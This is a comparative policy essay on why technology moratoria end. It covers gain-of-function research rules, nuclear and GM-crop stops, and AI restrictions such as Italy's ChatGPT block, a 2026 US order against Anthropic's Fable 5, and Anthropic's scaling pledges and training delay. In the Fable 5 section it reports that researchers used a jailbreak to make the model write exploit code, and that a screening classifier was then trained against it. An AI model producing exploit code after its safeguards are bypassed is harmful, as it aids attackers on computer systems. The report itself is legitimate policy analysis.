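Under the 2017 framework, NIH or another funding agency was supposed to refer a proposal to an HHS panel if the work was likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning an altered germ likely to be both highly contagious and highly deadly. Vaccine production and the monitoring of natural outbreaks were exempt. The panel judged, among other things, whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method.

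In the more than five years to early 2023, the panel examined three projects. The first two were flu projects led by Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose experiments had started the dispute. HHS approved both without announcing the decisions, and the public found out in February 2019 from a news report in *Science*. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that the government had not published the reviewers' names or their reasons.

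HHS officials replied that the reviews contained confidential business information and details of grant competitions. This is a fair reason to protect an unfunded proposal, but a weaker one for hiding who sits on the panel or why it approved a project. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS disclose more about the panel's membership and how it applied its criteria, but HHS had not done so by December 2025. Some of its officials told GAO they supported publishing general information about risk reviews, and the department promised to work on transparency but did not agree to the recommendation.

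When critics complained that officials rarely used the panel, the officials replied that the definition was deliberately narrow. The advisory board had also expected that only a small subset of projects would need review. Carrie Wolinetz, who ran NIH's science policy office when the framework began, defended the wider system in Senate testimony. She acknowledged that policy seldom moves as fast as science but argued that American oversight had kept adapting to new threats (Wolinetz, 2024).

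Three reviews could mean that very little of the research was dangerous, or that the agencies failed to refer projects that were. The agency that decided whether to refer a project was also the one that wanted to fund it. An NIH decision on research in Wuhan later made this weakness much more important.

### The argument over the origin of COVID-19

COVID-19 was first identified in Wuhan, where an institute collected and altered bat coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. In 2016, during the funding pause, an NIH committee considered some of those experiments and let them continue. NIH held that the pause did not cover them because the bat viruses were not known to infect people. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes emails in which committee members raised concerns but relied on assumptions instead of checking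 further. The group campaigns on the issue, so its reading is not neutral. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the HHS panel never reviewed the Wuhan work after 2017 either.

None of this shows that the research caused the pandemic. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the bat viruses in the NIH-funded studies were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. Many virologists think the virus came from animals sold at a market in Wuhan. The FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA lean towards a laboratory accident, the last two with low confidence. Several other intelligence agencies have leaned towards a natural origin, also with low confidence.

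The pandemic changed the policy debate by exposing a flaw in the 2017 definition. COVID-19 killed only a small fraction of the people it infected, yet it killed millions, and a laboratory virus like it might not have counted as deadly enough for review. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that this strengthened the case for overseeing a wider range of viruses. Some tightening would probably have come without COVID-19, since the advisory board had started discussing reforms in January 2020 before putting them off to deal with the outbreak.

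In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, to take effect a year later. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave it an A minus, although he was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the risky projects. The policy still left funding agencies to decide which experiments needed the stricter review.

### The 2025 order and the missed deadline

On 5 May 2025, the day before the Biden policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which replaced it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, and suspended it elsewhere until the White House had written a new policy. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, said at the signing that the public could now "say 'no, don't take this risk.'"

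Two days later, according to its *Implementation Update*, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work. In June it announced that it would suspend existing projects, and in July it named 40 of them. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, and almost none involved viruses. The choice annoyed people on both sides. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long opposed gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their own projects. He had no direct proof, but he could point to dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu that he thought fitted the definition.

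The order set a deadline of 2 September 2025 for the new policy, and the White House missed it by almost eleven months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts before it let him go in August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He said officials had argued over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds. Ebright blamed opposition inside NIH.

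### What the 2026 policy forbids

The White House released its policy on 28 July 2026. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. According to the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal money may not support work that seeks any of seven outcomes, achieves one or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society:

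- making a germ or toxin more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
- weakening the immune response or a vaccine's protection against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
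- recreating one that is extinct or eradicated

Work that only "could potentially" have one of these results may still get funding if a new independent body finds that the ban does not cover it. That body normally has 90 days to give its opinion, or 30 in an emergency or when national security is at stake. Researchers must certify in writing which category their work belongs to, and their institutions must report such research even when private donors pay for it. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Research done only on computers, including the design of new germs, remains legal and fundable unless it involves certain foreign institutions, but the White House will monitor how AI is used in biology.

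| Rule | Germs covered | Treatment of the riskiest work |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Flu, SARS and MERS viruses | No new funding, with exemptions |
| 2017 framework | Altered germs likely to be highly contagious and highly deadly | Funding possible after review by an HHS panel |
| 2024 policy (never took effect) | A wider range of germs | Funding possible after review by the department |
| 2026 policy | Any germ or toxin | No funding |

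### Objections from both sides

The American Society for Microbiology supports oversight of pathogen research but thinks the policy will hamper the response to future outbreaks. ASM (2026) called the line between banned and "potential" research ambiguous. The policy bans an experiment that carries a "substantial risk" of a forbidden result and requires only a review if experts would expect one with "non-trivial likelihood", but it does not put a number on either phrase. Scientists often cannot predict what an experiment will produce. A scientist who guesses wrong and fails to report it could lose five years of funding, so many may avoid the area.

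*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, as saying the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, was also dissatisfied, saying that officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive".

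Bhattacharya's best argument, made in *The Wall Street Journal*, is that funding agencies would no longer judge their own projects. The independent body does address a weakness of the 2017 framework, under which the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it. But researchers, their institutions and the funding agencies still do the first sorting. The new body can audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless, so how much changes will depend on whether it carries out those audits.

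The 40 projects remained suspended when the policy came out. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension would end once agencies had published detailed guidance and set up the review body, which they were supposed to do in October and November 2026. The 2014 pause had much the same condition. Work found to be only potentially dangerous can then resume under review, while the rest becomes ineligible unless the policy changes.

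### Why the lifting did not last

The president's party explains the changes in fetal tissue research policy, but not those in gain-of-function policy. Obama, a Democrat, imposed the 2014 pause. Trump, a Republican, lifted it in 2017 and banned much of the same research in 2026. Between Trump's two decisions, a pandemic started in a city where scientists did related work with American funding.

The unproven suspicion of an accident was enough to change the policy. Supporters of the research had to show that it was safe, which is impossible to do completely, while opponents needed only a plausible account of how it might have killed millions. NIH's secrecy made matters worse. If the agency had published its reasons for allowing the Wuhan experiments, its officials might have had a better defence in 2020 than a technical argument about definitions. Anger about lockdowns and distrust of health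 officials probably also contributed to the ban, but Congress and the White House had shown little interest in one before the pandemic.

The pause on gain-of-function research stayed lifted for more than seven years, compared with five weeks for England's fracking moratorium. This suggests that the end of a moratorium can look settled even when a single disaster could reverse it. Recombinant DNA research faced the same risk after 1975, but the accident people feared never happened.

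The rules were also easy to reverse because changing them did not require a vote in Congress. NIH lifted the pause with a notice, and Trump reinstated it with an order. A later president could drop the 2026 policy just as easily, and the policy provides for a review at least every four years. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would put an independent review board into law, so a president could not remove it alone. A committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025.

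## Restrictions on AI that have already ended or loosened

Pauses on pathogen research lasted for years, but restrictions on AI have been shorter or easier to get out of. Two government orders each ended within a month, and companies rewrote pledges they had made. Since November 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has also been delaying the training of its next model, and it alone will decide when to start.

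### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an emergency order against OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The order told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data but did not ban ChatGPT itself. OpenAI could not serve Italians without processing their data, so it cut off access from Italy. The trigger was a fault eleven days earlier that had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The regulator also complained that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data to train its models, had no legal basis for doing so, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT made false statements about real people.

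On 12 April the regulator published a list of demands, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding a notice about its use of data, a form that let Europeans object to it, and a screen asking Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements inside the model, so the regulator let it offer to delete people's data instead. A proper age-verification system was not due until September, so the stop ended partly on a promise, as at Asilomar.

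Among the stops on AI, this one had the clearest condition for being lifted. The regulator could set that condition because it wanted changes to notices, forms and account settings, which a company could make in two weeks. It did not ask OpenAI to show that the model was safe more broadly, which nobody then had an agreed way to do.

The regulator also faced pressure to end the block quickly. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called it disproportionate. Many Italians got round it with software that hides a user's location, and the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University found a jump in the use of such tools. But the regulator kept its main demands, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million over the original violations. OpenAI said it would appeal.

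The outcome depended on the company wanting to return. In January 2025 the same regulator ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose makers had told it that European data law did not apply to them. That time, the two sides did not reach an agreement within a month.

### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

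The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order gave no details of the security concern and did not specify what Anthropic would have to do to have the order lifted.

The order's legal basis was also new. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Since 2009 it had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A customer of Anthropic sued to overturn the order, but the government withdrew it before a court could rule on its legality.

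The department first narrowed the order on 26 June, letting a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later it lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

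Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but wrongly blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic's own account makes it doubtful that this new evidence of safety is why the restriction ended. On the day of the order, the company had argued that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 had removed very little danger, and the reassuring evidence had been available from the start.

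Over the eighteen days, the government mostly gained cooperation. The order therefore looks more like one of Herzog and Parson's bargaining moratoria than a stop that waits for a risk assessment. Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products. The government may have been motivated by criticism from industry and fear of helping foreign rivals, though The Next Web noted that this was commentators' analysis and that officials had not confirmed it.

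Things did not fully return to how they were before the order. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that in late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best product for eighteen days has reason to agree to such a request, even when the law does not require it.

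### Google's pledge not to build weapons

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone video under a contract called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and some resigned. In June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. The principles committed Google not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas and was willing to adapt its approach over time, but he set no conditions for changing it.

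Google removed the list of forbidden uses from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. The new principles promised human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", a standard that allows some weapons. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security.

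Human Rights Watch called the change "incredibly concerning". Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, said the change erased the work of employees who had campaigned for the pledge, and that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people.

Competition had increased, but it was also a convenient reason for Google to give. Its rivals had been moving in the same direction. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November. But Google had been returning to military work for years before it changed its written pledge in 2025. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and in April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. The staff who had forced the pledge on the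 company in 2018 had much less influence by 2025.

A government can penalise a company that refuses military uses of its AI. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, Bove reported.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge is the closest precedent for a pause on frontier AI because it concerned whether the company would keep building at all, while Google's concerned only what it would build. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of required safeguards. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", a commitment that PC Gamer quoted when the company dropped it. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar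 frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Anthropic's promise had exceptions from the beginning. The first version allowed the company to loosen it in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. Later versions said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

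The company could also change which safeguards counted as adequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without proper safeguards. But it no longer required the company's stricter level of protection to defend against some attackers inside the company. The change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that level. Anthropic never announced a pause under the policy, so the commitment was never publicly tested.

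Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the general promise with a conditional one. Under an appendix on competitors, Anthropic would "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it had a significant lead over its rivals, until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. The obligation would end if it lost the lead first. The policy also introduced regular risk reports, some with outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. The appendix remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

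Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and careful developers will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

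In his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, reported that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no company's safety commitments were worth anything. He thought press reports that Anthropic had abandoned its promise in order to win a race left a lot out but were not wrong.

Both positions have some merit. A pause by one company would do little if its rivals took its place. But Anthropic already faced competition when it made the promise in 2023, and people relied on the promise because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it hurt the company. An obligation that lapses when a rival catches up is weakest in a close race, when a company has the most reason to cut corners.

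### The delay that is running now

Nine months after dropping the general promise, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

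*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers, to safety and security work. The company had already moved dozens in recent months, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse-detection classifiers improve.

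Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It has published no test result or security standard that would determine when the delay ends, and no outside body has a vote. Outsiders may get some information, since the company agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called an earlier round of slowdowns in September a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

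According to Amodei, the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is therefore between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, and perhaps half of a typical lead over an American rival. The delay sets Anthropic back by less than that, because it has not paused its smaller-scale research. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects this work to make up for "some (but far from all) of the delay".

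Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be a serious deception, which somebody inside the company would probably expose. Neither had evidence, and only people with access to Anthropic's training plans from before November could say how much of the delay would not have happened anyway.

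Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period: for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

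Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), a Reuters report, took the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and the race between laboratories. Investors did not obviously object, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them. Competition is the more likely constraint, because a company that waits alone gives up the extra help of its newest model while its competitors keep using theirs. The loss is limited, because the company can keep working with its previous model. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer, but the wait could equally get shorter, and nobody outside the company could prevent that.

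In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that safe development is possible. If Anthropic came to think it could not be built safely, he says, "we would stop". He wants Congress to require waiting periods and to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards.

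RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post, defended this position with a rough calculation. If there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping alone. The weak point is the 20-point gap, which is the company's own estimate of how much better it is than its rivals. Every leading laboratory can make a similar estimate about itself, and if they all act on it, none of them stops. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic says it leads partly to pull other companies towards better safety practices, but he thinks its own practices are still "woefully inadequate" and that its lead makes others race harder.

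### From one company to a whole field

Both government orders took away products that people were already using. Anthropic said the June order recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Customers complained at once and the company lost money every day, so it had a strong reason to accept the regulator's terms. A pause on pretraining would withhold a model that nobody has used yet, so its absence would be harder to notice, much as Swiss farmers did not miss GM crops they had never grown. This suggests a pause on training could last much longer than these orders if the companies did not press to end it.

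Companies would probably also press to end a general pause of the kind some researchers propose, and more of them would be involved than in these cases. OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in June 2026 each had to satisfy only one government and could act without consulting anyone. In a general pause, several companies and at least two governments would have to agree on what met the condition for ending it. The Italian regulator's list of demands offers little help here, because a company can show that it has added a form, but nobody has a comparable way to show that a more powerful model will be safe.

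The changed pledges are better evidence about voluntary pauses than about binding ones. Google and Anthropic both cited competition as a reason for weakening their pledges, and an agreement that held their rivals back would remove much of that reason. Some of it would remain, because a company could still suspect a rival of training in secret, as the United States now suspects China of testing nuclear weapons.

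None of these stops lasted long enough to test the slower causes, such as an ageing population or a new generation of voters. They also leave the question of hardware overhang open. Developers kept training models throughout the Italian block and the American order, so unused computing power did not build up. Even Anthropic's delay holds back only one training run, and the company's other research continues.

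## What the cases show about each cause

The stops on AI were too short to test slow causes such as generational turnover, so the evidence on such causes comes from the older cases. The first table covers 22 stops that ended, including two company pledges. Its entries for trigger and underlying cause are judgements, and some historians would fill them in differently.

| Stop | Dates and length | Stated condition | Met? | Trigger for the ending | Underlying cause | Did the ending hold? |
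|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974–Feb 1975 (7 months) | Hazards assessed or contained | Loosely | Asilomar vote | Eagerness to restart, plus a containment plan | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts | 1976–Feb 1977 (about 7 months) | Residents' board reports | Yes | Board's report | National rules to adopt | Yes |
| US fetal tissue transplants | Mar 1988–Jan 1993 (4 years 10 months) | Advisers answer ten questions | Yes, in 1988 | New president | Change of party | Yes, by statute |
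| US stem cell limits | Aug 2001–Mar 2009 (7 years 7 months) | None | – | New president | Change of party | So far |
| EU approvals of GM crops | Oct 1998–May 2004 (5 years 7 months) | Labelling and tracing rules | Yes | Rules took effect | Trade complaint, doubtful legality | For imports |
| Kenyan GM ban | Nov 2012–Oct 2022 (9 years 11 months) | Review of health evidence | Yes, in 2014 | New president | Food shortage | No, 2 months |
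| Swiss nuclear moratorium | 1990–2000 (10 years) | Ten-year term | Yes | Expiry | Reliance on nuclear power | Until 2011 |
| Swedish nuclear phase-out | 1980–2010 (30 years) | None | – | Vote in parliament | Difficulty of replacing the electricity | Yes |
| Belgian nuclear phase-out | 2003–May 2025 (22 years) | None | – | New government | Gas prices | So far |
| Italian nuclear stop, first | 1987–2009 (22 years) | None | – | New government | Oil prices | No, 2 years |
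| Italian nuclear stop, second | June 2011–Sept 2026 (15 years) | None | – | New majority | Energy prices | So far |
| Taiwanese nuclear phase-out | 2016–Nov 2026 (10 years) | None | – | Referendum on election day | Demand for electricity | So far |
| English fracking | Nov 2019–Sept 2022 (2 years 10 months) | New safety evidence | No | New prime minister | Gas prices | No, 5 weeks |
| US, Soviet and British nuclear tests | Nov 1958–Sept 1961 (2 years 10 months) | Treaty talks, no rival test | Disputed | Berlin crisis | Soviet lag in weapons | Partly, until the 1963 treaty |
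| Soviet nuclear tests | Aug 1985–Feb 1987 (18 months) | US joins | No | Another American test | American refusal to stop | Until 1991 |
| French nuclear tests | Apr 1992–Sept 1995 (3 years 5 months) | Others' restraint | Partly | New president | Unfinished warhead programme | No, 5 months |
| Flu researchers' pause | Jan 2012–Jan 2013 (1 year) | Time for governments to discuss | Yes | Researchers' announcement | Wish to resume | Until Oct 2014 in the US |
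| US gain-of-function pause | Oct 2014–Dec 2017 (3 years 2 months) | Risk study and review policy | Yes | New review framework | Worry about bird flu | Until May 2025 |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Mar–Apr 2023 (4 weeks) | List of demands | Mostly | OpenAI's changes | Wish to return to the market | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 (18 days) | None published | – | Deal with the government | Both sides' interest in settling | So far |
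| Google's weapons pledge | June 2018–Feb 2025 (6 years 8 months) | None | – | None clear | Military contracts, competition | So far |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Sept 2023–Feb 2026 (2 years 5 months) | None | – | Policy revision | Competition | So far |

Several other stops are still in force.

| Stop | In force since | Stated condition | Met? | What has kept it in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
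| American nuclear tests | 1992 | Legal ban ends if another state tests | Yes, in 1998 | American lead in test data |
| Swiss GM cultivation | 2005 | Five-year term | Yes, in 2010 | Low cost, farmers' support |
| German nuclear exit | 2011 | None | – | Long notice, then dismantled plants |
| Swiss ban on new nuclear plants | 2018 | None | – | Referendum due in February 2027 |
| US gain-of-function research | May 2025 | New policy and review body | Pending | Suspicion about the origin of COVID-19 |
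| Anthropic's next training run | Nov 2026 | Company satisfied with its progress | Pending | Company's own decision |

Half of the 22 stops ended within three and a half years. The six nuclear power stops all lasted at least ten, partly because most were imposed by law or popular vote, which is harder to undo than an official notice. Reactors also take many years to plan and build, so a ban on them harms few people in the short term. We can't separate these two explanations using these cases.

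In thirteen of the stops in the two tables, it is clear whether the stated condition was met. Seven of these stops ended when it was met, four continued anyway, and two ended although it wasn't met. In the seven that ended when it was met, people could meet the condition by holding a conference, finishing a report, writing rules or waiting out a term, and nobody had to prove that the technology was safe. Meeting such a condition did not always end a stop. For example, the advisers on fetal tissue finished their report, but officials kept the ban because they objected to abortion.

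### Changes of government

A new government, leader or majority set the date of eight of the 22 endings, more than any other trigger. This fits political science research on how policies end. In *A theory of termination in the policy process*, DeLeon (1977) argued that governments rarely end policies, because doing so is politically difficult and emotionally unpleasant. In *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, DeLeon (1983) gave three reasons why they sometimes do: to save money, because a programme works badly, or because of ideology, which he thought mattered most.

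Later research supports him on ideology but suggests that endings are less rare than he thought. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, found that the US Congress often restructures or ends federal programmes, and linked this to changes in its partisan make-up. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, two of them examined all 2,059 federal programmes created between 1971 and 2003. A programme had a 4 to 5% chance of major change or termination in each of its first ten years, which adds up to more than a third over the decade. After that the risk fell, because interest groups and officials had had time to build up and protect the programme. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* also links major repeals from 1877 to 2012 to partisan change, reporting that they were most likely when a united party took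 control after a long time in the minority.

Krause (2015), in *How US cities dropped climate protection commitments*, tested DeLeon's three reasons on 526 American cities that had belonged to ICLEI, a network that helps local governments cut emissions. Cities with more Republican voters were more likely to leave, while those that had completed more of the network's steps were more likely to stay. Finances made little difference. The conservative Tea Party movement campaigned against the network, but cities with active Tea Party groups were no more likely to leave. In the case of fetal tissue research, party also mattered more than lobbying, in that case by patients.

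Party explains much less about gain-of-function research, where one president's two administrations made opposite decisions. It also doesn't explain the American moratorium on nuclear tests, which presidents of both parties have kept.

Moratoria also differ from ordinary policies in that they cost governments almost nothing. DeLeon thought in 1977 that shrinking budgets would force governments to consider ending more programmes, but budget cuts give nobody a reason to reopen a moratorium. O'Neill, Kapoor and McLaren (2019) traced Calgary's 2011 decision to stop adding fluoride to its water partly to an approaching need for new equipment, a kind of expense that moratoria rarely involve. Elections are one of the few occasions that regularly lead politicians to reconsider moratoria.

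### New evidence

Evidence of safety had the most influence when experts already controlled the details of policy. The Falmouth meeting helped NIH relax its rules on recombinant DNA, and the Gryphon study helped advisers narrow their concern about gain-of-function research to a few kinds of experiment. In both cases, officials had already decided that some of the work could go ahead, and the evidence helped them decide how much.

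Evidence had far less influence on whether to end a moratorium. In 2012, Swiss researchers found no specific harm from GM crops, but parliament extended the moratorium four months later. England lifted its fracking moratorium on the day it published a review that did not meet the stated condition for doing so. Alarming evidence, however, can lead to a ban quickly. Kenya banned GM crops within two months of a weak rat study, and did not lift the ban when the journal retracted the study.

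DeLeon noted in 1983 that formal evaluation was becoming more important in decisions to end policies, though ideology mattered most. Both can be true because a government that wants to end a policy needs something to cite. Kenya's cabinet cited its task force's recommendations eight years after receiving them. In most of these cases, new evidence was used to justify a decision already made. It was an underlying cause mainly in the later loosening of the recombinant DNA rules, and even there Wright's argument about commercial interests is somewhat persuasive.

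### Economic pressure and sudden shocks

The evidence for economic pressure as a cause is stronger. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the Belgian, Swiss and Italian parliaments and Taiwan's voters all turned against restrictions on nuclear power. They did so after the 2022 gas shock, with no comparable change in the evidence on safety. These decisions are not independent, so they count for less than four separate cases would. Kenya's cabinet also acted during a food shortage.

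Germany is the clearest case of economic pressure failing to end a phase-out. It faced the same gas shock as Belgium, and Greens were in government in both countries. Belgium kept two reactors for another ten years, while Germany, whose operators had long prepared to close, kept its last three for only a few more months. Sweden had begun to reverse its phase-out long before the 2022 shock. Economic pressure therefore seems to be an important underlying cause, but it has an effect only when people feel the cost and can do something about it. Higher electricity bills affect every voter, whereas Swiss farmers would have earned little or nothing extra from the GM crops then on sale.

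Sudden events often set the date of a decision. John Kingdon called them focusing events and argued that they help to open a brief window in which a problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood come together. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews later research and adds that many disasters change nothing, and that a single event seldom opens a window unless experience of the problem has already built up.

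That fits Fukushima, which led to bans within months where opponents of nuclear power were already strong, but not in France. It fits the 2022 gas shock less well. Belgium decided to keep its two reactors within three weeks of the invasion, but the repeals came three or four years later, after the window should have closed. High prices and worries about supply had lasted, so they probably acted more like slow pressure. The introduction to *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) describes a study of French opinion during the war in Ukraine, which found that emotion at first influenced how important people thought defence was, but practical judgements took over as the war continued.

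Among the shocks, accidents led governments to impose or reinstate moratoria, while shortages helped to end them. Birkland (1998) observed in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event. Berlusconi's 2011 nuclear moratorium was an attempt to contain the issue, but it failed because a referendum was already on the way.

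COVID-19 fits this theory poorly. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it was not a focusing event in the usual sense, because it was neither confined to one place nor a surprise to experts. The ban on gain-of-function research came five years after the pandemic began, once a president who wanted a ban had returned to office.

### Ageing populations and generational turnover

Only the bans on fetal tissue and stem cell research offer much of a test of demographic pressure as a cause, and the timing of changes in those rules does not fit the timing of America's ageing. Patient groups used ageing as an argument for ending the bans, but there is no good evidence that it ended them. Ageing hardly came up in the disputes over crops, reactors and weapons.

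Polls on nuclear power provide better evidence on generational turnover. Turnover explains little of the recent rise in support but more of the slow change in Sweden, so it is a modest underlying cause that acts over decades. In Germany it may even have favoured the nuclear exit.

Politicians turn over much faster than voters, and LegBranch found that repeal becomes more likely as elections remove the coalition that passed a law. Fifteen years after its second referendum, Italy passed a law reversing the result. That is long enough to replace most of a parliament.

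### Salient testimony

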